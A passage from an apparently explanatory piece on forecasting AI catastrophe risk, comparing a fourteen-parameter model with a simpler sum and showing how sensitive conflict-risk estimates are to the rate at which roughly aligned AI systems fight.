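She can check these answers against her separate answers to broader questions. In the humped example, the chance of a conflict catastrophe in worlds without a misalignment catastrophe should be 6.2 ÷ 75, or about 8%.

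The five-level model needs fourteen independent numbers, while the two-term sum needs three. Nobody can estimate all fourteen precisely, and Christiano claimed only half a significant figure for his estimates. But some of the numbers affect the result much more than others. Doubling the conflict rate at *a* = 0 in the humped example would add less than 0.1 points to conflict risk. Doubling it at *a* = 0.5 would raise conflict risk from 6.2 to 9.4 points, and halving it would lower the risk to 4.6. A forecaster who can add only one question should therefore ask how often roughly aligned AI systems would fight.
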